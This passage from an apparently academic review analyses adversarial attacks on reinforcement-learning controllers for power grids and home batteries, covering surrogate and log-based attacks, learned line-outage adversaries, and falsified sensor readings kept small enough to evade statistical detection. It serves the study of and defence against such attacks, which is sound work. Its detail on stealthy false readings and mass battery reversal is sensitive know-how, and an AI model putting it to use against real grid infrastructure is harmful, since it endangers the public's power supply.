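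Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) offer a possible explanation in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of game-playing agents. They propose that an attack transfers when the surrogate and the victim use their inputs in similar ways, even if the networks are otherwise very different. Any competent load-shedding agent should respond to a low voltage at bus 4. An attack that concentrates on the most influential readings is therefore likely to change ones that matter to every agent, whereas one that spreads small changes over all the readings may depend more on the details of SAC's weights.

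Inkawhich and colleagues also note that an attacker needs unlimited access to the victim's environment to train a surrogate agent, an assumption they call rather unrealistic. Here the surrogate and both victims learned the same task on the same simulated grid, from the same seven quantities. Someone attacking a real utility would have to train on an approximate model of its grid, and the attack might transfer less well.

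Huang and colleagues changed the stalling characteristics of the air-conditioner motors by 10 per cent to test how their own agent coped with modelling errors. Researchers could use the same change to find out how accurate the attacker's simulator has to be, by training the surrogate on the altered grid and the victim on the original.

### What the results leave open about access

The *transfer ratio* measures how much of an attack's effect remains when the attacker has to use a surrogate. It is the reward an agent loses to an attack built on another agent, divided by the reward it loses to an attack built on itself. Suppose an agent loses 18,000 points to an attack built on SAC. If it would lose 20,000 to a white-box attack, which uses its own weights, the ratio is 0.9 and keeping the weights secret reduces the damage by only 10%. If it would lose 36,000 to the white-box attack, the ratio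 is 0.5 and secrecy halves the damage.

The ratio can't be calculated for the DQN or PPO victim because Wan and colleagues report only transfer results for these two and white-box scores only for SAC. They write that the transferred attack is less effective than the white-box one, which they call consistent with common sense. They base this on voltage curves from a single test run, which can't establish the average difference.

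SAC's white-box results are a poor substitute for the missing DQN and PPO results, because agents trained for the same task can differ greatly in how fragile they are. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for small disturbances that would make simulated robots break safety limits. For one walking robot, with the same limit on the disturbance, the search succeeded in 1.26 per cent of cases against an agent trained with the A2C algorithm and 14.83 per cent against one trained with SAC. They disturbed the robot's actual position and motion rather than its measurements, so the figures don't carry over to power grids. Still, the DQN may have lost more than PPO because it was more fragile, not because the attack transferred to it more easily.

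This also weakens Wan and colleagues' conclusion that attacks transfer better from agents with continuous actions to agents with discrete ones than in the opposite direction. They built every transferred attack on SAC, a continuous agent. To test the opposite direction, they would have had to build an attack on the DQN and use it against SAC or PPO. Their results support only the narrower finding that attacks built on this SAC agent hurt this DQN more than this PPO agent.

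The discrete agent may be easier to stop because a small shift in the DQN's Q-values can change its action from shedding 20 per cent of the load at a bus to shedding none. The same false readings might lower PPO's choice from 20 to 12 per cent, which still helps the voltage, and PPO can shed more a moment later. But discrete choices can also protect an agent, since a shift too small to change which Q-value is highest doesn't change the action. We would need to test several agents of each type to tell which effect is larger.

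A controller that never sheds load would be a useful baseline for all three agents. Its score doesn't depend on any agent's weights, and it equals the score an agent would get if a recovery-targeted attack succeeded at every step. If the DQN's score under the transferred attack were already close to that baseline, an attacker with the same goal could gain little from also having the DQN's weights.

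### The attacker's goal and the agent's gradients

The study gives much better evidence about the effect of the attacker's goal than about the effect of access. On SAC, the attacker had the weights in both the untargeted and recovery-targeted versions of each attack, so comparing them isolates the effect of the goal. The switch to the recovery-targeted version multiplied the lost reward by 4.3 for FGSM and 7.3 for I-FGSM.

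The attacker's goal may matter more than access to the agent's weights. With full access to SAC, the untargeted attacks made its score 2.5 to 4.1 times as bad but hardly affected voltage recovery. The recovery-targeted attacks on PPO used a surrogate instead of its weights, yet they made its score at least 3.7 times as bad and raised the bad-recovery ratio by 15 percentage points. The effect on the DQN was even larger. The recovery-targeted attacks therefore kept voltages low for much longer than the untargeted ones, despite lacking the real weights.

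These comparisons involve different victims, so SAC might have been harder to attack, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference because the recovery-targeted attacks severely affected SAC too. An untargeted white-box attack on the DQN and PPO would settle this. If it also left their voltage recovery almost unchanged, the difference would come from the attack's goal. Keeping the weights secret would not hide that goal, because anyone who understands under-voltage load shedding knows that the agent has to shed load.

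## Competition-winning topology agents and learned adversaries

Wan and colleagues could choose "no load shedding" as their target because they already understood voltage emergencies. Guessing which attack would do the most harm is much harder on a large transmission grid. Pan and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which they tested against agents that had won L2RPN contests.

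The attacker disconnects lines, and the experiments don't separate the damage caused by the outages from the damage caused by the agent's bad responses. This makes it hard to tell how much an operator gains by keeping an agent secret.

### From random opponents to trained ones

The first opponent in the contests chose its attacks at random. Omnes, Marot and Donnot designed it for the second contest of 2020 and describe it in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2021). Once every 24 hours, at a random time, it took one of ten lines out of service for four hours. The probability of picking a line was proportional to its current loading divided by its average loading. A line that usually runs at 40 per cent of its limit and has risen to 80 gets a weight of 2, while one that usually runs at 80 and has risen to 88 gets only 1.1. This rule favours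 dangerous outages but still spreads the attacks over all ten lines.

Omnes and colleagues also defined the worst possible opponent, a policy that minimizes the agent's expected total reward even when the agent plays its best reply. They mention training an opponent but didn't try it, because they would have needed reliable and varied agents to train it against. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), contest organizers also preferred randomness because they didn't want agents to learn the opponent's habits and adapt to them.

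A later contest shows that this can happen even with a random opponent. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, built a controller for a 118-bus grid with three regions. Under the contest's rules, the opponent can't attack a region while one of its attackable lines is out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region, which cut the number of attacks over 764 test scenarios from 2,378 to 62. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that this reduces the grid's spare capacity, which an attacker free to choose other lines could exploit. They suggest replacing the fixed opponent with adversaries that have their own goals.

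Researchers had already trained attackers in other settings. Wu and colleagues credit Pinto and colleagues with treating reinforcement learning as a zero-sum game between an agent and an opponent. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) proposes using Q-learning to find the best sequence of attacks on a networked system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection* (2020), Yu, Gao and colleagues trained several attackers to take out lines together, in stages. The grid had no learned controller and responded by conventional means, adjusting generators and shedding load. The trained attackers caused 21 to 86 per cent more loss of generation than existing methods.

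Pan and colleagues instead had a neural network control the grid. *Automating Power Networks*, a workshop version of the study by Pan, Lee and Zhang, describes the results as the first evidence that learned adversaries are effective against power-grid agents.

### The adversary's decision problem

The adversary has the same kind of problem as the agent, with the goal reversed. It reads the state of the grid and picks a line to disconnect. The simulator works out the new flows, and the agent sees them and responds. The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign changed, so training pushes it towards

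the policy ψ that minimizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ to r_T are the agent's rewards over the run. The agent's own policy stays fixed throughout. To the adversary, the agent is just part of the environment, like the laws that determine the power flows.

The adversary learns to cause early blackouts because the agent earns nothing after one. A blackout at step 35 of an 864-step run removes the reward from the remaining 829 steps, whereas raising the grid's running costs would lower the reward only a little.

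The adversary could target about a sixth of the grid's 59 lines, or roughly ten. It could attack at most once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, which is almost six times as often as the contest opponent attacked. At that rate, if each outage lasted four hours, as in the contest, the agent would have had only ten minutes between outages.

### Learned and random outages

The main tests used two contest winners. The KAIST agent won the spring 2020 contest, which had no opponent. The PARL agent, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, won the second contest that year, which included an opponent. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that Baidu's team narrowed the agent's possible actions to 1,000 and refined its neural network with an evolutionary search.

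The table gives the average reward over ten test scenarios, with the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout in brackets. The larger grid has 36 substations. The PARL agent's rewards are in thousands and on a different scale from the others, because Pan and colleagues lacked the data to convert them. "Weighted random" follows Omnes and colleagues' idea of favouring heavily loaded lines.

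| Adversary | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, larger grid | PARL, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 (813) | 41.2 (738) | 772.9 (864) |
| Random | 19.0 (343) | −67.6 (55) | 94.7 (104) |
| Weighted random | 18.9 (322) | −69.7 (44) | 139.9 (155) |
| Learned | −15.4 (160) | −80.8 (35) | 6.0 (7) |

The learned adversary did the most damage in all three cases. But on the larger grid, random outages caused 89 per cent as much reward loss as the learned adversary for the KAIST agent, and 88 per cent as much for PARL. Training the adversary made a large difference to the reward only on the 14-bus grid, where random outages caused 61 per cent as much loss.

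The learned adversary had little room to do better than random attacks on the larger grid, because the KAIST agent's score can't fall below −100 and random outages had already lowered it to −67.6. Under random attack, the agent lasted only 55 steps on average, long enough for one or two outages. For a large share of the attackable lines, an outage must therefore have been fatal or nearly fatal to this agent, so picking the worst line couldn't do much more damage.

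The learned adversary looks more impressive against PARL when judged by survival time. Random outages took almost nine hours of simulated time to cause a blackout, while the learned adversary needed about 35 minutes and a single attack. An operator might be able to step in during those nine hours, so this difference could matter more than the last 12 per cent of the reward.

PARL's quick failure under random attack is surprising, because it had coped well with random outages in the contest. Omnes and colleagues report that it scored 61.05 with their opponent present, on a scale where 80 means completing every scenario. Pan and colleagues' tests caused an outage every four hours, compared with one a day in the contest, which probably explains part of the difference.

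### Working out the transfer ratios

Pan and colleagues then trained an adversary against each of three agents and tested it on all three. The agents were KAIST, NANYANG, which came third in the spring 2020 contest, and the weak, value-based D3QN baseline. The rows show which agent each adversary trained against, and the columns show which agent it attacked. The figures are again average reward and, in brackets, steps before a blackout. For the attacked agents, they used the lowest score from three attempts.

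| Adversary | KAIST attacked | NANYANG attacked | D3QN attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 (790) | 2.7 (451) | −80.5 (128) |
| Trained against KAIST | −81.7 (18) | −64.9 (98) | −91.2 (27) |
| Trained against NANYANG | −49.2 (118) | −50.6 (186) | −92.2 (27) |
| Trained against D3QN | −23.1 (444) | −6.8 (409) | −94.1 (25) |

The transfer ratio is the reward an agent loses under an adversary trained against a different agent, divided by the reward it loses under its own adversary. The KAIST agent's reward fell from 47.9 to −81.7 under its own adversary, a loss of 129.6 points, and to −49.2 under the adversary trained against NANYANG, a loss of 97.1. The ratio is 97.1 / 129.6, or about 0.75. The next table gives every loss, with the transfer ratio in brackets.

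| Adversary | KAIST's loss | NANYANG's loss | D3QN's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against KAIST | 129.6 (1.00) | 67.6 (1.27) | 10.7 (0.79) |
| Trained against NANYANG | 97.1 (0.75) | 53.3 (1.00) | 11.7 (0.86) |
| Trained against D3QN | 71.0 (0.55) | 9.5 (0.18) | 13.6 (1.00) |

The NANYANG agent lost more to the adversary trained against KAIST than to its own, which gives a ratio of 1.27. The gap of 14 points is well beyond the reported standard errors. Training against NANYANG could in principle have produced the more harmful policy, so NANYANG's own adversary was evidently not the best possible. An agent's loss to its own adversary therefore reflects only what one round of training achieved, and a ratio based on it can overstate how well an attack transferred.

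One possible reason is that NANYANG was harder to learn against. Pan and colleagues note that it combines two agents and picks between their actions, which they think may make it more robust. They also observe that training against a stronger agent produces a stronger adversary. The results for KAIST and NANYANG fit this pattern, since both lost most to the adversary trained against KAIST and least to the one trained against D3QN.

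This makes sense because the D3QN agent blacks out the grid after 128 steps on average even without an attack, so an adversary trained against it gets rewarded whichever line it picks. The adversary therefore gets little training signal about which outages would defeat a competent controller. Against NANYANG, it reduced the agent's reward by only 9.5 points, a ratio of 0.18.

The D3QN agent's own ratios of 0.79 and 0.86 mostly reflect the bottom of the scale, so they are weak evidence of good transfer. The agent starts at −80.5 and the scale ends at −100, so it can lose at most 19.5 points. If every adversary blacked out the grid immediately, the agent would lose 19.5 points each time and every ratio would be exactly 1, even if the adversaries had learned nothing. The survival times are close to that extreme, since all three adversaries ended the agent's runs after 25 to 27 steps.

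### The missing row for random outages

The transfer table has no row for random outages, but earlier results on the same grid allow a rough comparison. Random outages lowered the KAIST agent's score by 108.8 points, while the adversary trained against NANYANG lowered it by 97.1 and the one trained against D3QN by 71.0. Picking lines at random would therefore have done more damage to this agent than either transferred adversary.

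The KAIST agent did worse under random outages than under the transferred adversaries. It scored −67.6 under random outages, compared with −49.2 and −23.1 under the adversaries, and lasted 55 steps, compared with 118 and 444. The comparison is imperfect because the agent's unattacked score was 41.2 in one table and 47.9 in the other.

A trained adversary might do worse than a random one against a new victim because it always attacks the same few lines. If the victim can handle losing those lines, the attacks will keep failing, while a random adversary soon tries others. This explanation is a guess, because Pan and colleagues don't report which lines each adversary chose.

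If random outages would score about 0.84 on the same measure, a ratio of 0.75 means the attacker has kept none of the benefit of training against the victim, rather than three-quarters of it. The adversary trained against KAIST may well have beaten random outages when it attacked NANYANG, but there are no random-outage results for NANYANG to check this against.

### What the two labels describe

Pan and colleagues call their attack "white-box" when the adversary trains against the agent it will attack, and they describe it as an upper bound on the strength of a learned adversary. In practice it is a black-box attack with a simulator, because PPO updates only the adversary's network and needs nothing from the victim except its responses.

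Access to the agent's weights might not help an attacker much here. When falsifying readings, an attacker can use the gradient to work out which way to push each of a hundred numbers by a small amount. But a line is either connected or disconnected, and there were only about ten lines to choose from, so an attacker who can run the agent in a simulator could try each outage. Planning a series of outages is harder, but that too requires running the agent rather than reading its weights.

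The gray-box attack, which Pan and colleagues call "black-box transfer", is meant to use a copy of the grid agent that the attacker trains. But the published tests transfer attacks between different types of agent, such as from KAIST to NANYANG. They don't include the more obvious case, in which an attacker who knows how the KAIST agent works trains a new one with the same code and uses it to attack the original. That attack might well transfer better than the 0.75 from NANYANG, and testing it would show operators more directly how much protection they get from keeping the training method secret.

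### Critical lines or fragile agents?

Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's code or training algorithm isn't a sufficient defence, because the adversaries they trained transfer between agents. They suggest that the adversary learns a concept of "critical lines" instead of exploiting the quirks of one agent.

If that is right, the attack may have little to do with the agent. Falsified readings transfer because two agents react to them in similar ways, whereas an outage could appear to transfer between two controllers that have nothing in common except the grid they run.

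Some outages defeat every controller tested on them. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, examined 39,635 failed runs by two advanced topology agents and one agent that did nothing, on a 118-bus grid with a contest opponent. Losing the line between substations 21 and 22 always led to failure. Only one generator could then supply the area beyond it, and its remaining lines overloaded and failed in under three steps. This outage caused 4,057 of the failures, about a tenth. Lehna and colleagues regard it as a design error in the test grid.

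Pan and colleagues excluded lines that caused an immediate blackout, but they might have missed a line whose loss causes one through a cascade of two or three steps. An adversary that found such a line on their grid would transfer perfectly to every agent, and we would learn nothing about neural networks from the result.

Other evidence shows that the controller often matters a great deal. In Lehna and colleagues' data, 9,225 of the do-nothing agent's failures belonged to a group marked by disconnected and overloaded lines, compared with about 1,400 for each of the two advanced agents. Omnes and colleagues simulated the loss of each of their ten attackable lines in turn. For every line, an overload was less likely if the PARL agent had been running the grid than if a simple rule had only been reconnecting lines. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues disabled their controller's trick of holding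 lines open, it still completed 679 of 764 scenarios despite 2,378 attacks, compared with 152 for an agent that did nothing.

As a defence, Pan and colleagues retrained the KAIST agent against its learned adversary, which raised its average survival under that kind of attack from 46 steps to 333. With this practice, the agent could therefore survive many of the outages that had previously defeated it, at least for a while.

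Lines are thus probably critical to different degrees. Losing a few of them may be fatal whatever the controller does, while losing others is dangerous only if the controller has left the grid in a bad arrangement or reacts badly afterwards. The transfer table is consistent with this. If all three adversaries had found the same universally fatal lines, they would have done similar damage to NANYANG, but its losses ranged from 9.5 to 67.6 points.

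The simplest way to separate the two causes would be to attack a controller without a neural network. An agent that does nothing would make the results easy to interpret, because it scores 0 on Pan and colleagues' scale when nobody attacks. If the adversary trained against KAIST also blacked out the do-nothing grid within about 18 steps, the outages would explain most of the damage. If the do-nothing grid survived much longer, the KAIST agent's own actions must have been making things worse.

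A rule-based controller would be an even better comparison, since doing nothing is a poor way to run a grid. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) compared several controllers on the second 2020 contest's grid, with its random opponent. Their best rule-based controller scored 48.90 and their learned agent 49.12, which was not a statistically significant difference. If a learned adversary hurt the learned agent much more than the rule-based controller, that would be evidence of a weakness specific to the neural network.

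The attacks need a similar baseline, one that uses no information about the agent. The opponent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) is one example, targeting any line whose loading is above a threshold. Yu and colleagues' attackers observed only which lines were in service. An adversary trained on a grid where no agent acts would also have no information about the agent it later attacked. If it did as much damage to the KAIST agent as the adversary trained against that agent, knowledge of the agent would have added nothing.

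Pan and colleagues' conclusion about secrecy is probably right for this type of attack, but the random outages are better evidence for it than the transfer results. Random outages cut the winners' reward by more than 70 per cent, and an attacker needs no information about the agents to cause them, so hiding the code can't prevent them. Against an attacker who can disconnect lines, an operator would gain more by protecting the lines than by hiding the code. Yu and colleagues found that choosing the right 4.83 per cent of lines to protect reduced the loss of generation by 7 to 18 per cent compared with other defence schemes.

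## A battery controller attacked through a copy trained on its logs

Secrecy might protect an agent better against false readings than against line disconnections, because false readings do damage only through the agent's own decisions. Broda-Milian and colleagues tested this on agents that control a battery. They attacked each agent first using its weights, then through a surrogate trained on logs of its observations and actions. Wan and colleagues' load-shedding study did not report results for both kinds of attack on the same agent.

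### One building and its battery

The agents ran in CityLearn, an open-source simulator of buildings with batteries, solar panels and other equipment. Each agent controlled the battery of one residential building. Every hour it received 31 numbers, including the outdoor temperature, sunlight, electricity price, the building's load, the battery's charge, and forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. It then set how much the battery would charge or discharge. One run covered a year. The underlying measurements came from a Californian study of homes with solar panels.

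CityLearn divides each result by the building's result without the controller. An electricity score of 0.88 means that the building drew 12 per cent less from the grid than it would have otherwise, and a score above 1 means that the controller made things worse. The study also reports the average daily peak and ramping, the sum of hour-to-hour changes in demand.

The first two agents were a PPO agent (the "discrete PPO" below), which chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging, and a SAC agent, which could choose any level.

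### Changing the action or reversing it

If zᵢ is the score that the discrete PPO's network gives to action i, and y is the action it would choose on the true readings, an untargeted attack tries to lower

DL = z_y − max zᵢ, over all actions i other than y.

Once DL falls below zero, the agent chooses a different action. Suppose it scores "charge at 40 per cent" at 5.0, "charge at 50 per cent" at 4.8 and "discharge at 10 per cent" at 3.5. DL is 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2, and the easiest way to close that gap is to make the agent charge at 50 per cent. This counts as a successful attack, even though the battery does almost the same thing as before.

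Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore restricted the alternatives to a group G:

GDL = z_y − max zᵢ, over the actions i in G.

G contains every discharging action when the agent intends to charge, and every charging action when it intends to discharge. GDL is 1.5 in the example, so the attacker has to change the scores more, but a successful attack should now make the battery do the opposite of what the agent intended.

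Most attack software accepts only the first formula, so the study adds a "bifurcation" layer to the end of the attacker's copy of the network. The layer outputs two numbers, the highest charging score and the highest discharging score, which here are 5.0 and 3.5. An ordinary untargeted attack then has only one alternative to aim for. The layer also removes a weakness of the GDL formula, which an attacker could satisfy by lowering the score for 40 per cent charging to 3.4, even though 50 per cent charging stayed at 4.8 and the battery would still charge. SAC's network outputs a single number y, so the layer returns y and −y, and the attack pushes y towards the opposite sign.

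The third method, which the researchers call "optimally targeted", tries to make the controller take the worst action. They trained another PPO agent with the reward reversed, so that it learned to waste electricity, and used its choice each hour as the target.

The attacks used three algorithms to find the false readings. PGD and auto-conjugate gradient (ACG) search for the most damaging change within a budget, while the Brendel and Bethge method (BB) searches for the smallest change that succeeds. The PGD attacks had a budget of 0.05, where 1 is meant to be the full range of a reading.

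| Agent and attack | Electricity use | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete PPO, no attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Discrete PPO, untargeted ACG | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Discrete PPO, untargeted BB | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Discrete PPO, optimally targeted BB | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |
| Discrete PPO, untargeted PGD | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Discrete PPO, bifurcated PGD | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
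| SAC, untargeted PGD | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| SAC, bifurcated PGD | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 |

The untargeted ACG and BB attacks changed about 99 per cent of the discrete PPO's actions but raised its electricity score by only 0.03 to 0.05. Wan and colleagues' untargeted attacks on load shedding failed in a similar way.

The optimally targeted attack more than tripled electricity use. CityLearn counts the electricity a building draws from the grid but does not subtract what it sends back, so a battery that repeatedly charges and discharges can produce a very large total. But the attack needed changes about ten times larger than the untargeted attacks did. It altered the temperature by several degrees every hour, which someone could notice by checking a thermometer.

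Bifurcation did more damage than an untargeted attack with the same budget. It raised the share of hours when SAC's battery did the opposite of what the agent intended from 27 per cent under the untargeted attack to 95.7 per cent, and the discrete PPO's share from 4.2 to 26.1 per cent. The two agents reportedly performed almost identically when not attacked. If SAC's normal electricity score was therefore also about 0.88, bifurcation increased its loss from 0.14 to 0.36. The discrete PPO's loss rose from 0.01 to 0.08, but the building still used less electricity than it would have with no controller.

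### Would anyone notice?

Broda-Milian and colleagues then weakened the bifurcated PGD attack until its false readings looked plausible. They lowered the budget to 0.03, which would allow a change of 0.8°C if outdoor temperatures ranged over 27°C during the year. They did not change the clock or solar-output readings, and they kept all readings within their normal limits so that sunlight, for example, could never be negative. That last restriction alone removed more than a third of the damage. The solar and net-consumption readings needed special treatment because CityLearn scales them differently, so an ordinary budget could change them by many times their real value.

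This stealthy attack still raised SAC's electricity use by nearly 10 per cent. To see whether it was detectable, the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy, a test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. To learn how much normal data vary, they split the year of true readings into random halves 100 times, putting 12 hours of each day in each half. The false readings differed from the true ones by less than the two halves did in any of the 100 splits.

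The comparison favors the attacker in one respect. Each false observation is a slightly altered copy of a true one from the same hour, whereas the two halves contain different hours and would differ somewhat anyway. However, a real operator wouldn't have the true readings and would have to compare the false ones with earlier years, when the weather and the household's habits were different.

The same test easily detected the attack when the researchers applied it to the changes between consecutive hours. PGD calculates each hour's false readings separately, so it might add 0.03 to a reading at noon and subtract 0.03 at one o'clock, making the reading appear to drop by 0.06 more than it did. An operator could look for this jitter, but it is much clearer over a year than in any given hour. Under attack, 97.6 per cent of the hour-to-hour changes were still within the normal range. An attacker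 who needs only a few hours of false readings might therefore finish before the pattern becomes obvious.

### Fixed levels or any level

SAC and the discrete PPO differ in both their training algorithm and their actions. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers trained a PPO agent that could choose any level and ran the stealthy attack on all three agents. The table shows how much each agent's score rose.

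| Score | Discrete PPO | Continuous PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peak | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Ramping | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

Fixed levels cut the rise in PPO's electricity use under attack by about three-quarters. Broda-Milian and colleagues emphasize this result, which is useful to designers because, without an attack, the discrete agent performed about as well as SAC. Fixed levels helped less on the other two measures, reducing the attack's effect on PPO's daily peak by about a third and on its ramping by only 9 per cent. The attack also increased the discrete agent's ramping more than SAC's.

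The two PPO agents differed in their training as well as their actions. The continuous one kept learning to leave the battery idle, and it needed a different reward and 80 times as many training runs to reach a similar electricity score. Some of its fragility could come from that training.

Wan and colleagues found the opposite. Their attacks hurt the discrete DQN more than the continuous PPO. The number of choices may explain part of the difference. The DQN had only two options at each bus, whereas the battery agent had 20 levels, and many wrong choices were close to the right one. Probably neither study supports a general rule that discrete actions are safer.

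### What an eavesdropper can see

The surrogate attack comes from Inkawhich and colleagues, who wanted a method for attackers with no access to the victim's environment. Their attacker can alter the agent's observations but otherwise only listens in. They define four "snooping" threat models by which signals the attacker sees:

| Threat model | What the attacker sees | What the substitute network learns to predict |
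|---|---|---|
| S | Observations | The next observation |
| SR | Observations and rewards | The total future reward |
| SA | Observations and actions | The agent's next action |
| SRA | All three | Any of these |

None of the four involves querying the agent. An attacker with all three signals can also predict which moments matter most and attack only then.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested these substitutes on DQN and PPO agents that played four Atari games. They first trained the agents to withstand random noise, because small amounts of it ruined the play of ordinary agents. The network that predicted actions, which they call an imitator, worked best. Attacks built on it did about as much damage as attacks built on a surrogate agent trained in the game itself. Attacks built on a network that predicted rewards generally needed a larger budget, and those built on one that predicted the next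 observation worked worst in most games.

The imitator's success matters because a record of an agent's inputs and outputs, perhaps from an operator's historical archive, seems much more likely to leak than the agent's weights.

### The attack without the weights

Broda-Milian and colleagues used the SA version. They recorded a year of a battery agent's observations and actions and trained a surrogate network to predict the action from the observation. An automatic search chose the surrogate's size and shape, so the attacker didn't need to know the agent's architecture. They added the bifurcation layer, computed the gradient on the surrogate and sent the resulting false readings to the real agent.

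The attack took a single gradient step, as in FGSM, although PGD is stronger when the attacker has the weights. Inkawhich and colleagues had found that a repeated attack with momentum did no better than one step on Atari agents, and suggested that further steps fit the false input too closely to the surrogate. Wan and colleagues similarly found that I-FGSM, their best attack on SAC, was not among those that transferred best.

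With a budget of 0.05, the surrogate attack raised the discrete PPO's electricity score by about 0.03, and white-box bifurcated PGD raised it by 0.08. The transfer ratio is therefore about 0.4 when measured by electricity use instead of reward. For SAC, the surrogate attack needed a budget of about 0.06 to raise the electricity score to 1, an increase of roughly 0.12. White-box PGD raised it by about 0.36 with a budget of 0.05, so the ratio is at most a third.

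These ratios are approximate because the study reports the surrogate results mainly as curves and the two attacks use different algorithms. Still, both attacks targeted the same victim, and the attacker without access to the weights did less than half as much damage as the attacker with access.

The attacker can make up for this with larger changes to the readings. On the discrete PPO, the surrogate attack cancelled out the controller's saving with a budget of about 0.13, but attacks with budgets above 0.03 were statistically detectable in this simulation. Keeping the weights secret and checking the readings therefore work best together. If nobody checks the readings, an attacker with only the logs can use a larger budget to do as much damage as a careful attacker with the weights, but the logs are much less useful if the operator would notice anything above 0.03.

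Random noise had no significant effect on electricity use even at 0.2, so the surrogate must have learned something useful about its victim. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' transferred adversaries were no more effective than random outages against the KAIST agent.

The researchers also trained a discrete PPO agent against a learned adversary that falsified its readings. This agent lost much less to the bifurcated surrogate attack, but it saved less electricity when nobody attacked. They concluded that the trade-off wasn't worth it for a home battery that might never face an attack, although it could be for a large storage plant.

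### How much has to leak?

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, varied the size of the log. They attacked agents that balanced a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. The attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of an agent's behaviour, including its rewards, and also had a copy of the simulator.

In the first test, the attacker used the copy to decide when to attack and which action to force. Six to eleven attacks per run lowered every victim's score by at least 477 points, in a task where a full run lasts 500 steps. The size of the log made little difference. The test assumed that every attempt to force an action would succeed.

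The second test dropped that assumption and counted how often false readings built on the imitation really changed the victim's action.

| Recorded steps | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 74.7 |
| 2,500 | 78.2 | 151.5 | 113.0 |
| 5,000 | 175.1 | 156.4 | 173.9 |

The figures are average successes per 500-step run. The attack almost never fooled the DQN with 1,000 recorded steps, but succeeded about a third of the time with 5,000. Broda-Milian and colleagues' year of hourly data contains 8,760 steps, but their agent takes far more inputs than a pole-balancing agent, so the step counts can't be compared directly.

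An attacker can also use records from a controller other than the victim. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated vehicles and drones trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour. The attacker had 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and never queried the victim, but could train a surrogate in a matching simulator. It also used the recordings to learn a score for how much a situation differed from safe behaviour, and chose false readings to raise that score. When the recordings came from a different controller trained for the same task, the attack did about as much damage as with the victim's own recordings, with a median ratio of 1.03.

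Fan and colleagues also tried the attack on a small wheeled robot by altering the processed camera and motion data that its controller received. The robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs, but never did so under random noise of the same size. They also measured the share of each run that the robot spent breaking speed or turning limits, or lost by leaving the track. This share was 9 per cent with no attack, 65 per cent when the attack used the surrogate and 82 per cent when it used the victim's own gradients, so the surrogate attack caused about three-quarters as much added harm. A simpler attack, which tried only to change the robot's action as much as possible, reached 84 per cent with the victim's gradients but 35 per cent with the surrogate. These results suggest that a well-chosen goal matters more when the attacker lacks the weights, though the white-box figures come from only five runs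 each.

### From one battery to a grid

The battery experiments couldn't produce a blackout because CityLearn doesn't model the wider grid. It replays recorded weather and prices, and the grid supplies all the power the building draws. The results show how much false readings can change one agent's behavior, but not how they would affect voltages, line flows or other customers.

An attacker would have to manipulate many batteries at once to harm a grid. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maleki, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that switch large numbers of household devices at the same time. It compares the effect to half-time in a popular football match, when British viewers put their kettles on and demand changes by several gigawatts. Operators can prepare for that change, unlike one caused by an attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite simulations of the Polish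 grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5 per cent of the load could, with the right timing, start a cascade of failures.

Broda-Milian and colleagues treat total electricity use as the most important measure for grid stability, but a year's total shows little about when the electricity is used. Suppose a home draws 1 kW on average. A 10 per cent increase is 100 W, so an attacker would need ten million homes to add a gigawatt. If each home's battery could instead switch from discharging at 5 kW to charging at 5 kW, 100,000 homes could add a gigawatt within the same hour. The reversal rates of 26 and 96 per cent are therefore more worrying than the electricity scores, but they don't show whether an attacker could reverse thousands of batteries at a chosen moment.

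If a manufacturer installed the same agent in every home, an attacker might be able to train a surrogate for all of them on one leaked log. If each agent instead learned from its own household, the attack would have to transfer between agents, which the study didn't test.

The attacker would also have to alter readings in each home, and someone who had taken over the batteries themselves could just order them to charge. Maleki and colleagues mostly describe such direct attacks. Broda-Milian and colleagues reply that altering readings takes less access than taking over the controller and may hide the cause. False readings are therefore most useful to an intruder who can reach the sensors but not the equipment. For that intruder, it would matter whether the attack required the controller's stolen weights or only a log to train a copy on.

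## Query access to voltage and topology agents

An attacker with neither an agent's weights nor a log of its behaviour may still be able to submit false readings and see how the agent responds. Chen and colleagues attacked voltage and topology agents this way. They estimated the gradient from the responses, then used PGD to choose the false readings, as a white-box attacker would.

### Estimating a gradient from outside

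The technique is called *finite differences*. The attacker raises one reading by a small amount δ, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the loss J in the two cases:

∂J/∂sᵢ ≈ [J(s + δeᵢ) − J(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

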